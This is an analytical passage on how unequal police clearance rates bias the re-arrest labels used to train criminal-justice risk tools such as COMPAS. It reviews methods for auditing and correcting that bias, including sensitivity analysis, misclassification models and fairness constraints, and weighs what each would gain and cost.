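Victim surveys include crimes that police never heard about, so an auditor can use them to estimate what share of all crimes led to an arrest. Blumstein and Cohen did this for Washington, DC, in 1979 by combining police arrest rates with survey data on how often victims reported crimes to police. Their method assumed that victims were equally likely to report every crime of the same type by offenders of the same race.

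*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* shows why that assumption is risky. Victims knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey but 85% of those in police records, so the two sources contain different mixes of crime. The paper's incident-by-incident estimates account for this difference. Its unadjusted results, which matter most for labels, are below.

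| Share of all crimes leading to arrest (standard error in points) | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 9% (3) | 17% (5) |
| Aggravated assault | 25% (3) | 34% (4) |
| Simple assault | 18% (4) | 22% (4) |
| Sex offences | 5% (20) | 5% (19) |
| All four | 17% (5) | 21% (7) |

Overall, Black offenders were about 81% as likely to be arrested as White offenders (17% versus 21%), but the 4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The sex offence figures are too imprecise to use.

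This comparison works poorly for a single county. The survey data behind these estimates identify broad regions and whether a crime happened in a metropolitan area, but include little else about location, so the method will miss cases where residents of one city report far fewer crimes than similar people elsewhere. The comparison also gives the chance of arrest for each offence, whereas a label records whether police arrested a person at least once.

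Self-reports avoid that last problem because they concern individuals. An auditor asks released people in confidence what offences they have committed, then checks their answers against their arrest records. If 150 people in each of the invented groups admit a violent offence, and police arrested 84 in A and 66 in B, the labelling probabilities are 56% and 44%. With so few people, even this 12-point gap is only just statistically significant.

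Dishonest survey answers could hide the bias. If a third of B's 84 uncaught offenders denied their offences, B's apparent labelling probability would rise to 54% (66 / 122), almost the same as A's. Similar errors appear even when researchers ask about arrests instead of crimes. *Examining divergence across self report and official data sources* found that many young people reported arrests that were missing from official records, while many others did not mention recorded arrests. The link between demographic characteristics and arrest patterns also tended to differ between the two sources.

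### Comparing clearance within departments

An auditor can use an agency's case files to find which victims' cases less often lead to an arrest. The auditor groups every recorded case by offence, department and year, then compares the share that ended in an arrest for each victim group. Comparing cases within a department separates unequal treatment from differences between cities like Memphis and Nashville, but if a tool was trained on data from several cities, the auditor also needs the arrest rates for those cities combined.

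Because labels are attached to offenders, the auditor next estimates which victims each group of offenders harms. Many unsolved cases have no description of the offender, so the auditor may have to use only solved ones. In the invented city, solved cases suggest that 86% of the victims of A's offenders and 27% of the victims of B's offenders belong to A, when the true shares are 80% and 20%. The estimated gap in labelling probabilities is still close to the true one, at 11.7 percentage points instead of 12. The error could be much larger where clearance also depends on the offender's group.

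An audit of a small department can detect only large gaps in clearance rates. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between rates of 60% and 40%, an auditor needs about 95 cases from each victim group. For rates of 44% and 40%, the auditor needs about 2,400 per group. Case files also omit unreported crimes, so a department with equal clearance rates could still produce unequal labels.

### Training on a different outcome

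Another check is to train the same model on two outcomes and see whether the higher-scoring group changes. In the invented city, group A scored higher on violent re-arrest and group B scored higher on any re-arrest, only because police enforced drug laws more heavily against B.

An auditor who did not know the true offending rates could not be sure of this, because B's members might really commit more drug offences, in which case both rankings could be right. The auditor can use a change in ranking to decide where to look, but an unchanged ranking does not rule out bias, since both labels may be biased in the same way.

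*Man and machine* places more confidence in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missing a court date, but these outcomes measure a different behaviour. One group may miss more hearings than another because its members live farther from the courthouse, even if they commit no more crime.

Developers could train two models to predict the same offence, one on arrests alone and the other on arrests plus exceptional clearances, in which police identified an offender but could not make an arrest. If the second model raises one group's scores much more than the other's, the arrest label was missing more of that group's known offenders. Neither model's training data would include offenders whom police never identified.

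The method is more informative when one of the outcomes is close to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use health data that record both patients' need for care and their medical spending, a proxy for it. They cite research in which training on the true outcome reduced racial inequality and improved accuracy. For crime, auditors can construct a "true" outcome only by making assumptions, as Zilka and colleagues did with simulated records.

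### How much label error would overturn a result

Sensitivity analysis starts from the finding of an ordinary audit and asks how many missing arrests it would take to reverse it. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova use α for the share of a group who reoffended without a recorded re-arrest. If police arrest nobody wrongly, α follows from the re-arrest rate r and the labelling probability c:

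α = r × (1/c − 1)

In the invented city, α is 13.2 percentage points in A and 16.8 in B.

The effect on a tool's error rates depends on how it scored these hidden reoffenders. The formulas below use four shares of a group: TP (rated high-risk and re-arrested), FP (rated high-risk but not re-arrested), FN (rated low-risk but re-arrested) and TN (rated low-risk and not re-arrested). The formulas give the lowest and highest possible true values, provided α is no larger than either FP or TN.

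| Measure | Lowest true value | Highest true value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | (FP − α) / (TN + FP − α) | FP / (TN + FP − α) |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders rated low-risk | FN / (FN + TP + α) | (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α) |
| Precision: share of people rated high-risk who reoffend | TP / (FP + TP) | (TP + α) / (FP + TP) |

COMPAS had a measured false positive rate of 23% and a measured false negative rate of 48% for White defendants. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such defendants, of whom police re-arrested 400, the tool would rate 208 of the 400 high-risk and 192 low-risk. It would rate 138 of the other 600 high-risk and 462 low-risk. If 120 of those 600 had reoffended without being re-arrested, α would be 12 percentage points.

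| Measure | Against re-arrest | Possible range against reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% to 95% |

The false positive rate is 4% if COMPAS rated all 120 hidden reoffenders high-risk, and 29% if it rated them all low-risk. These extremes are unlikely, but re-arrest data alone cannot rule them out. If the tool rated hidden reoffenders high-risk at the same rate as the reoffenders police caught, the false positive rate is 16%, the false negative rate is 48% and the precision is 78%.

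### What the analysis found for COMPAS

The researchers chose an α of 12 points because it raises the reoffending rate of White defendants in the COMPAS data to the re-arrest rate of Black defendants. With the rates equal, the racial gap in error rates grew for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders. Some people had attributed the gap to different recidivism rates, but if that were the whole explanation, the gap should have disappeared.

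COMPAS had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate for White defendants than for Black defendants. Counting White defendants who reoffended but were not arrested as reoffenders would narrow the false positive gap only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of them high-risk, and the false negative gap only if it had rated more than 52% of them high-risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so missing arrests of White defendants cannot explain the whole disparity.

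A small amount of hidden reoffending could overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated. An α of 4 points among White defendants could make the tool fail the regression test, depending on their scores, and at 7 points it might fail whatever their scores. A second test, which compares re-arrest rates at each of the ten score levels, initially found no sign of miscalibration. Just 20 hidden White reoffenders, all at level 8, would reverse that result. It would take 30 if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any level could be hidden.

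The same method can overturn a finding of unfairness. The researchers trained a tool on Pennsylvania sentencing data and tested it on 55,031 people. It appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk. But the tool would be calibrated if, in addition to the 13,552 White people with a recorded reoffence, another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded. For that to be true, police would have had to miss only 6.9% of White reoffenders.

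These calculations assume that the records of Black defendants are complete and that all the missing arrests are among White defendants. That fits drug enforcement, but unequal clearance of violent crime may call for the opposite assumption. The error-rate formulas apply to each group separately, so an auditor can give each group its own α and test both assumptions.

The measured gaps in arrest rates are large enough to matter. If police re-arrested 40% of a group, an α of 4 points would mean they had caught 91% of its reoffenders, and an α of 7 points would mean 85%. In the 16 states, the arrest rate for recorded violence was 75% as high for Black offenders as for White offenders. The COMPAS thresholds do not apply exactly here, because they concern missing arrests of White defendants and a label that includes other crimes. Still, a finding of calibration is weak evidence of fairness if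 an error of this size would overturn it.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness*. An auditor draws a diagram of what influences the label and sets a maximum share of wrong labels, and the software searches for the best and worst results consistent with the data. The software reproduced the COMPAS ranges. Instead of assuming that police make no false arrests, it can also assume that every wrong label is a false record of reoffending.

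Fawkes and colleagues tested 14 standard datasets and found that small errors could make many fairness results meaningless. In an income dataset, 5% wrong labels combined with 5% of people missing were enough to push the worst-case gap in error rates to its maximum possible value. This combination matters for risk tools because people who escape arrest never enter the training data. Demographic parity, which compares how often the tool rates each group high-risk, was the measure least affected by errors, but it ignores outcomes and so doesn't measure whether those ratings are right.

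### Estimating the errors from the data

Sensitivity analysis requires a value for α from an outside source. Misclassification models are meant to estimate the errors from the same data, using assumptions in place of the missing true labels.

One rule assumes that some people are certain to reoffend and that police are equally likely to catch every reoffender in a racial group. Under these assumptions, if the highest predicted chance of re-arrest in a group is 85%, police would be missing 15% of its reoffenders. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* applied this rule to COMPAS data with four types of model and estimated that police missed 12–18% of White reoffenders and 7–12% of Black reoffenders. A stricter rule, which assumes that everyone is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, gave estimates of 54–55% for White reoffenders and 42–44% for Black reoffenders.

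The paper treats these figures as unreliable because the assumptions are unlikely to hold. In the invented city, where everyone has a 30% chance of reoffending, the first rule would greatly overestimate how many reoffenders police miss. The highest predicted chance of re-arrest in A is 16.8%, so the rule would put the share of A's reoffenders that police miss at 83%, when the actual share is 44%.

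Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) used a more elaborate model in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* to study 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. The data did not show which defendants later reoffended or missed court, outcomes they call pretrial failure. They treated the recommendation from the state's risk tool (the VPRAI) and the judge's decision to detain or release as two imperfect measures of whether each defendant would have failed.

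The model has three linked parts:

- The chance of pretrial failure depends on missed court dates, unemployment, drug abuse and previous violent arrests.
- The tool's recommendation depends on whether the person would fail and on race.
- The judge's decision depends on whether the person would fail, the tool's recommendation and race.

The software starts with an initial estimate of each person's chance of failing, fits the three parts to those estimates, uses the results to improve the estimates, and repeats until they barely change. Two opposite solutions fit the data equally well, because the model does not determine which of its two hidden groups would fail. The researchers chose between them by assuming that the tool does better than chance.

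| Estimate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detaining people who would fail | 49.3% | 86.0% |
| Judge detains people who would fail | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Judge detains people who would not fail | 39.7% | 51.4% |

These results depend heavily on leaving race out of the first part. The model assumes that a Black and a White defendant with the same four risk factors are equally likely to fail, so it attributes any remaining racial difference to errors by the tool or the judge. But the VPRAI does not use race, so the difference in its recommendations must come from inputs that the first part omits, such as the current charge. If those inputs help predict failure, the model counts some correct recommendations as errors.

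Hochstedler Webb and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the four risk factors in their model are accurate, but unequal clearance distorts the arrest records among them. Some estimates also rest on very little information. For Black defendants who would fail but whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimated chance of detention was 100%, with a very large standard error. The study is therefore weaker evidence for any particular share of detentions being wrong than for judges detaining Black defendants more often than White defendants with similar recorded risk factors.

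### Methods from 2026

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also compares otherwise similar Black and White people and attributes the remaining difference in the COMPAS data to bias. It justifies this by stating that no empirical evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Victims' descriptions of offenders are evidence on that question, at least for violence. In Beck's figures, Black people's share of serious violent offending, based on those descriptions, was close to their share of arrests. As in the invented city, unequal policing and unequal offending can produce the same gap in re-arrest rates, and this method would attribute the gap to bias in either case.

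Computer scientists have developed other methods for finding wrong labels, mostly in images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* calculates how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes on test cases and flags the examples that contribute most. This method found deliberately altered labels among handwritten digits and chest X-rays. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for groups with unusually high label error without needing a set of correct labels. According to the paper, its measures indicate possible bias but do not directly estimate the true error.

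Re-arrest data would be harder for both methods. A chest X-ray mislabelled as healthy still shows the disease, but a row in a court's table contains no sign of an unsolved robbery. If police consistently miss one group's offences, that group's false 0s look normal. The test cases would also contain the same errors.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines inputs and proves that heavy policing can limit a tool's precision for a group even when offence rates are equal. Suppose that 5% of each group will commit violence and a tool flags 60% of them. Among people who will not commit violence, it flags 10% in a lightly policed group and 20% in a heavily policed group, where they have longer records. Its precision is then 24% in the first group and 14% in the second. An auditor who finds such a gap should check whether prior arrests mean the same thing in both groups. Low clearance can produce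 a similar gap, because a correctly flagged person whose new crime goes unsolved counts as a false alarm.

### An audit procedure for an agency

An agency could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Link each person's arrests across police agencies, and compare scores with re-arrests as in an ordinary calibration audit.
2. Calculate arrest rates by victim group for each offence, first within departments and then for all the departments in the training data together. Count exceptional clearances separately.
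3. Use descriptions of offenders to estimate whom each group harms, and survey data to estimate how often victims report. Turn these into a plausible range of labelling probabilities for each group.
4. Convert the ranges into values of α, recalculate the tool's calibration and error rates, and record the smallest error that would reverse each finding.
5. Retrain the model on at least one other outcome and investigate any change in the ranking of groups.
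6. Report whether each group's scores are probably too high or too low relative to the others, or state that the direction is unknown.

The last answer may be common because the survey estimates in step 3 are imprecise. If the direction is clear, the agency can consider the changes described in "Methods for correcting the bias".

| Field the agency needs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Personal identifier shared between agencies | Attaches later arrests to the right person |
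| Victim's group, for cleared and uncleared cases | Shows whose cases go unsolved |
| Offence, date, place and department | Allows comparison of similar cases |
| Offender's description and its source | Shows whom each group harms, and whether police knew before the arrest |
| Victim's call or officer's discovery | Separates investigations from patrol arrests |
| Type of clearance, with the suspect's identifier | Separates arrests from exceptional clearances |
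| Charge, conviction or release after arrest | Helps to identify possible false arrests |
| Score, inputs and dates in custody | Lets auditors rerun the tool and exclude time when a person could not reoffend in public |

An auditor can compare clearance rates between groups only if police record the victim's group when they open a case. Suppose police clear 60 of 100 cases with victims from group A and 40 of 100 with victims from group B, but record the group only when they send a case to prosecutors. The usable records then contain 60 cases from A and 40 from B, all cleared, and the auditor would calculate a clearance rate of 100% for both groups.

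## Methods for correcting the bias

If an audit suggests that a group's scores are too low, developers can change the labels, the inputs or the finished scores, police can solve more of the neglected cases, and courts can stop using the prediction. The statistical corrections all depend on assumptions about crimes that nobody recorded, and a wrong assumption can make the scores worse.

### Dividing by the labelling probability

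The simplest correction divides a group's violent re-arrest rate by the chance that a reoffender from that group gets a positive label. In the invented city, 13.2% of group B's released defendants are re-arrested for a violent offence, and a reoffender from B has a 44% chance of a positive label. Dividing 13.2% by 44% gives 30%, the true reoffending rate. For group A, 16.8% divided by 56% also gives 30%.

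Developers can make the same correction while training a model by weighting the rows. Each arrest in B counts as 2.27 reoffenders (1 / 0.44). For every 1,000 people from B, the 132 arrests then count as 300 reoffenders, and developers reduce the total weight of the 868 people labeled 0 by the extra 168, to 700. They still do not know which 168 people reoffended, so they have to assume that those people resemble the ones police caught. That would be wrong if police mostly miss older or more careful offenders.

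If developers estimate B's labelling probability at 30% instead of 44%, B's corrected rate becomes 44%. B's members would then score 47% higher than A's, a larger error than the 27% gap the correction was meant to remove.

### Why NIBRS cannot supply the probability

Fogliato and colleagues argue that NIBRS alone cannot supply this number, even though it records offences and arrests for millions of incidents.

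One problem is unreported crime, since police learned of only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. Suppose that 30% of group B's members reoffend, that victims report 40% of these offences, and that police make an arrest in 44% of the reported cases. The labelling probability is then 17.6%, and 5.3% of B's members are re-arrested. A developer who divides that 5.3% by the 44% arrest rate from police records would estimate that only 12% reoffended. The comparison between the groups would still be right if victims of A's offenders reported just as rarely, but NIBRS data can't show whether they do.

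NIBRS also leaves out most of the reasons an offence did not lead to an arrest. It records almost nothing about how hard detectives worked or whether witnesses refused to talk, so a developer cannot tell how much of a low arrest rate comes from neglect. Correcting the overall bias does not require that information, but Fogliato and colleagues note that the law may require a correction to target a specific practice, such as discriminatory patrols.

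Because the files have no identifiers for offenders, they give the chance of arrest for each offence, whereas a re-arrest label covers everything a person does in two years. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups, A and B, reoffend, and that half of these reoffenders commit one offence and half commit five. If the chance of arrest for each offence is 56% in A and 44% in B, the re-arrest rates are 23.2% and 20.8%. Dividing these rates by the chance of arrest for each offence gives estimated reoffending rates of 41% for A and 47% for B. Both are far above the true rate of 30%, and B wrongly appears riskier than A. The correct divisors are the shares of reoffenders arrested at least once, 77% in A and 69% in B, but calculating them requires knowing how often people offend.

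Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining NIBRS with victim surveys, detailed police files and people's own accounts of their offending. Most of those accounts come from young people in a few places, such as adolescents in a long-running study in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. These young people's chances of arrest may differ from those of older defendants elsewhere.

### Estimating the label and the truth together

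In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) propose a method that allows for uncertainty about the labelling process. It estimates the unknown true outcome together with the process that turns it into a recorded one. Analysts express their existing beliefs about that process as a prior, which gives a probability to each plausible value, and the software combines the prior with the data.

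In the invented city, an analyst might believe that B's labelling probability is between 35% and 55%. The re-arrest rate of 13.2% would then mean that 24% to 38% of B's members reoffend. In the model, a label of 0 is also only weak evidence that a person did not reoffend. With the true probabilities, a person from B whom police did not re-arrest has a 19% chance of having reoffended, compared with 16% for a person from A.

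Mikhaeil and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which police enforcement varies between neighbourhoods. Their model has two linked equations:

behaviour = β × policing + individual differences

arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + chance

Policing is the level of enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. β is the strength of its link with criminal behaviour, α is how much it raises arrests for the same behaviour, and γ is how strongly behaviour leads to arrest. The equations apply to the past and the future, and a person's past and future behaviour are correlated, so past arrests help predict future crime.

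Arrest data cannot separate α from β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that arrests rise by α + γβ for each unit of policing. If γ is 0.4, this total is 0.48 both when α is 0.4 and β is 0.2 and when α is 0.24 and β is 0.6. The same arrests could therefore come from stricter enforcement or from more crime, and the choice between these explanations depends on the prior.

Mikhaeil and colleagues had generated the data, so they could centre the priors for β and γ on the true values. With these priors, the predictions were about as accurate as those of a model trained on actual behaviour, and the errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. Ordinary models trained on arrests made errors that varied with neighbourhood, whether or not neighbourhood was an input. When the researchers used wrong priors, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for β made the errors vary with neighbourhood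 again.

A second test used real health data, including blood tests that show who has diabetes. Earlier research had found that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with it. Uninsured diabetics are therefore comparable to offenders whose cases police seldom solve. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, especially for uninsured people. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead assumed that an uninsured person needs more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and used the earlier research to set the size of the difference. Their predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests.

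The correction worked because blood tests had measured undiagnosed diabetes. No comparable test exists for unsolved robberies, and criminal behaviour is, in the paper's words, "virtually impossible to quantify". For crime, the method is more useful for showing how much a score depends on the assumptions, as sensitivity analysis does in an audit, than for producing a single corrected score.

Mikhaeil and colleagues also warn that using group membership to correct a score may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Developers in the invented city could avoid this problem by correcting for district instead. A reoffender has a 55% chance of a positive label in the north and a 45% chance in the south, so dividing each district's re-arrest rate by that chance gives a reoffending rate of 30% in both. But developers would need a reliable estimate of unrecorded crime in every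 district.

### Leaving out inputs that mainly predict arrest

Developers who cannot estimate the labelling probability may still be able to drop inputs that mostly reflect it. The rule that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived, which favours dropping an input whose correlations with arrest and with crime have opposite signs, follows from a more general equation:

added error = added spread in the scores − 2 × covariance of the fuller model's scores with the true outcome

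The error is the average squared difference between the score and the true outcome. The spread is the variance that the extra input adds among people who are alike on the other inputs. The covariance measures how closely the fuller model's scores follow the true outcome among such people.

In the invented city, a model that uses only district gives scores of 16.4% in the north and 13.6% in the south. By the equation, including district reduces the error only if true reoffending is higher in the north by more than about 1.4 percentage points, which is half the difference in re-arrest rates. An input can therefore be worth dropping even if it is weakly correlated with crime in the same direction as with arrest.

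Developers can calculate the spread from police records but not the covariance, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate reoffending under a wide range of assumptions. For a 30-year-old with one earlier arrest, their formula gives a 31% chance of reoffending in an ordinary district and a 6% to 77% chance in a heavily policed one.

Researchers trained two models to predict medical spending, using health data in which the true outcome is known. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the care programme had.

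If label errors were random, extra inputs would generally help, so the rule matters only where errors differ systematically. Dropping inputs also doesn't correct errors that all groups share, so the model would still score everyone in the invented city at half their true risk.

### Fairness constraints on COMPAS

A fairness constraint requires a model's predictions to satisfy a rule about groups. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Indiana Law Journal, 2025), Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai argue that such constraints need not make predictions of crime less accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy against re-arrest. If re-arrest is biased against Black defendants, a model that predicts re-arrest less accurately may predict crime more accurately.

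Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimate the effect of race on COMPAS scores by comparing Black defendants with similar people of other races. They do this in three ways, by weighting the groups to look alike, by matching individuals, and by fitting a causal forest, which uses many decision trees to group similar people. The estimates range from 12.4 to 19.0 points.

The article describes these figures first as a gap in risk scores and later as a gap in recidivism rates, which are different things. It also reports controlling for criminal history, but its listed variables include no measure of prior arrests. Part of the gap may therefore reflect longer records, which could come from more offending, heavier policing or both.

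The researchers then tested two constraints. Demographic parity requires that equal shares of each group be rated high-risk, and equalized odds requires the same error rates in each group. For each constraint, a program trained a series of models on reweighted data, and the researchers compared one of them with an unconstrained model. The table uses their counts for 621 Black people and 623 others. The researchers knew which of these people were actually re-arrested within two years.

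| Model | Rated high-risk (Black / other) | Re-arrested people rated low-risk (Black / other) | Predictions that matched re-arrest (Black / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 35% / 13% | 41% / 69% | 73% / 76% |
| With demographic parity | 2% / 1% | 95% / 96% | 59% / 72% |
| Before equalized odds | 48% / 22% | 24% / 50% | 75% / 78% |
| With equalized odds | 25% / 10% | 51% / 72% | 74% / 78% |

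The parity model treats the groups alike by rating about 98% of people low-risk. It is barely more accurate than rating everybody low-risk, which would be right for 58% of Black people and 71% of everyone else.

The equalized odds result supports the article's argument better, because accuracy hardly changed. But error rates measured against re-arrest remained unequal, and the model rated only about half as many people high-risk as before.

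Mayson describes a similar outcome in a study by the criminologist Richard Berk, who adjusted data on juvenile offenders to achieve demographic parity. His model missed 92% of the violent re-arrests of White juveniles and 98% of those of Black juveniles. Arrests for violence were more common among the Black juveniles, and most violence occurs between people of the same race. Mayson therefore argues that, to the extent arrests reflect crimes, Black victims would suffer most of the harm from these errors.

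Wu (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, proposes a constraint that keeps differences in false negative rates within a set tolerance instead of requiring exact equality. If developers find several models that predict re-arrest equally well, they can also choose the one with the smallest gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite this possibility as another reason to doubt that fairness must reduce accuracy.

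### Whether arrests are biased enough to justify equal scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They think it does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests. It is therefore crucial to know how large that bias is.

In the data, police re-arrested 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others. Equal scores for the two groups would be correct only if both reoffended at the same rate. In that case, Black reoffenders would have been about 47% more likely to be re-arrested than other reoffenders.

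A gap of that size is plausible for drug offences. The article cites figures in which Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. At those rates, Black users would be almost three times as likely as other users to be arrested.

The evidence on violence is much less favourable to the argument. Black offenders were 75% as likely to be arrested as White offenders in the 16 states, and about 130% as likely in Beck's national figures, which include unreported crimes. If a 42% to 29% gap in re-arrests were entirely due to violence, the true reoffending rate among Black people would be nearly twice the White rate using the 75% figure, and 13% higher using the 130% figure. Giving both groups equal scores would overcorrect in either case.

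Some of the article's evidence is also weaker than it appears. It cites Lantz and Wenger's study of co-offenders for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence, but the average difference in the odds of arrest in that study was 3.1%. It also cites 2006 data for the claim that Black people have a high arrest rate for violence but a lower conviction rate. In those data, they made up 39% of people convicted of violent felonies, which is no lower than their 36% share of arrests for serious violence in Beck's 2018 figures.

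Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see further support in a study that found a racial gap of about 11 points in pretrial detention, close to their own estimates for COMPAS. But detention also depends on judges and on who can afford bail, so the two gaps may have different causes.

The COMPAS label covers any new misdemeanour or felony, so the figures for violence do not apply to it directly. If most of the label is drug arrests, equal scores could be close to correct or still leave some bias. If most of it were robbery arrests, and police caught a smaller share of Black robbers than of other robbers, equalising the scores would lower Black defendants' scores, which would already be too low.

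### Changing the label

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that drug arrests are so skewed that developers should avoid using them to predict recidivism. Predicting violent re-arrest instead of any re-arrest would exclude drug arrests, but in the invented city it would also bring back the full 27% gap caused by unequal clearance. Violent re-arrests are also rarer, so there are fewer cases to train the model on.

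Training on convictions can make the gap worse where prosecutors are less likely to accept cases with Black victims, as Rizzotti found in Chicago. Suppose arrests in the invented city lead to conviction in 70% of cases with victims from A and 60% of cases with victims from B. A reoffender would then have a 38.4% chance of getting a positive label in A and a 27.6% chance in B, so A's average score would be 39% higher than B's.

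Fogliato and colleagues recommend designing some tools for a single type of offence, because arrest rates vary so much between types. On average across the states they studied, police made an arrest in 63% of aggravated assaults and 35% of robberies. If one person has a 30% chance of committing an aggravated assault and another has a 30% chance of committing a robbery, their chances of arrest are 18.9% and 10.5%. A single tool covering all violent offences would score the first person much higher, while separate tools for each offence would not compare the two people.

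But this does not remove any racial gap within an offence, and robbery had the widest gap. Domestic violence may be a better candidate, and tools that predict it already exist. The victim usually knows the attacker, and some places require police to make an arrest, so the label depends less on detective work, though it still depends heavily on whether the victim calls the police.

### Separate models for separate places

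In Detroit, as in Memphis, a local model would avoid much of the bias that comes from pooling police departments. Detroit accounted for 36% of Michigan's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders but only 2% of those by White offenders. Police made an arrest in 20% of cases in Detroit and 43% in the rest of the state, but within the city they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

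A local model would help less in South Carolina, where Fogliato and colleagues found large racial gaps both inside and outside the main cities. They add that most places lack the data to build their own tool. A small county might have only a few dozen violent re-arrests to learn from.

Scores from different local tools also mean different things. Because arrest rates differ, a person with a 30% chance of committing one simple assault would score about 8% on a tool trained in Memphis and 16% on one trained in Nashville. Under a single statewide cut-off of 10%, that person would be released in Memphis but detained in Nashville.

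### Solving more of the neglected cases

Better investigations would make the labels themselves more accurate. If police in the invented city cleared 60% of cases with victims from B, as they do for cases with victims from A, every reoffender would have a 60% chance of a positive label, and the re-arrest rate would be 18% in both groups. Raising both clearance rates by 10 points instead would help less, because A's scores would still be 22% higher than B's.

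Boston's reforms suggest that police can raise clearance rates, though perhaps without narrowing the racial gap. The evaluation did not examine whether the reforms changed anyone's risk score.

A risk tool would benefit slowly, because developers would have to wait two years for new labels and defendants' records would reflect the old clearance rates for much longer. B's re-arrest rate would also rise from 13.2% to 18% without any change in behaviour, which could look like an increase in crime.

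Pressure to raise clearance rates could also lead police to make arrests on weaker evidence or to clear more cases by exceptional means (without an arrest), so a department would need to track arrests and their outcomes as well as its clearance rate.

### Who gains and who loses from a correction

Correcting for unsolved cases raises the scores of the group whose cases police neglected, relative to the other group. Suppose the court in the invented city has to decide on 1,000 defendants from each group and can detain 1,000 people in total. With uncorrected scores, it detains all 1,000 defendants from group A. Corrected scores give everyone the same risk, so the court chooses 500 people from each group by lottery. The table counts one offence for each released reoffender.

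| | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| People detained from A | 1,000 | 500 |
| People detained from B | 0 | 500 |
| Violent offences against members of A | 60 | 150 |
| Violent offences against members of B | 240 | 150 |

The total number of offences is the same, but members of B suffer 90 fewer and members of A suffer 90 more. However, 500 more members of B are detained, 350 of whom would not have reoffended, while 500 more members of A are released.

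Leaving the scores uncorrected is therefore unfair to A's defendants and to B's potential victims. But the correction would raise the scores of people from B because police failed to catch others in their group, even though they may have had nothing to do with the unsolved crimes. Solving those crimes would instead place the consequences on the people who committed them, after a court had examined the evidence.

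Correcting the scores to make the system fairer could greatly increase detention if the cut-off stays the same. The corrected score is 30% for everyone, so a court that kept its old rule of detaining everyone who scored above 15% would detain everyone in both groups.

### Mayson's case against technical fixes

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror, because any method of prediction projects past patterns into the future. Where groups do offend at different rates, she attributes the difference to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity. Changing the scores would leave those conditions in place. Where the records are distorted, she objects to adjusting the scores because the adjustment would depend on unknown offending rates.

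That objection is too strong if there is some outside evidence on who gets caught. Developers who leave the labels alone are still assuming that police catch the same share of reoffenders in each group. In the invented city, a reoffender from B is 79% as likely to get a positive label as one from A. A correction based on any figure between 62% and 100% would leave a smaller gap than no correction. But developers would have to know that the true figure was below 100%, and for many real tools even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

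Mayson argues that abandoning risk tools would not solve the problem, because judges would still make predictions from the same unequal past, only less visibly. A fairer score also doesn't guarantee a fairer decision. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score.

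Mayson proposes that courts define more clearly which risks matter, and that they not restrict anyone's liberty because of a risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion. Where the data are good enough, she wants courts to usually respond to high risk with support, such as drug treatment or help with housing, instead of restraint. A score that was too high would then waste a place on a programme instead of putting someone in jail.

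Unequal clearance would still affect who got help. If the court in the invented city had 1,000 places on such a programme and used the uncorrected scores, it would offer every place to members of A, even though members of B were just as likely to reoffend.
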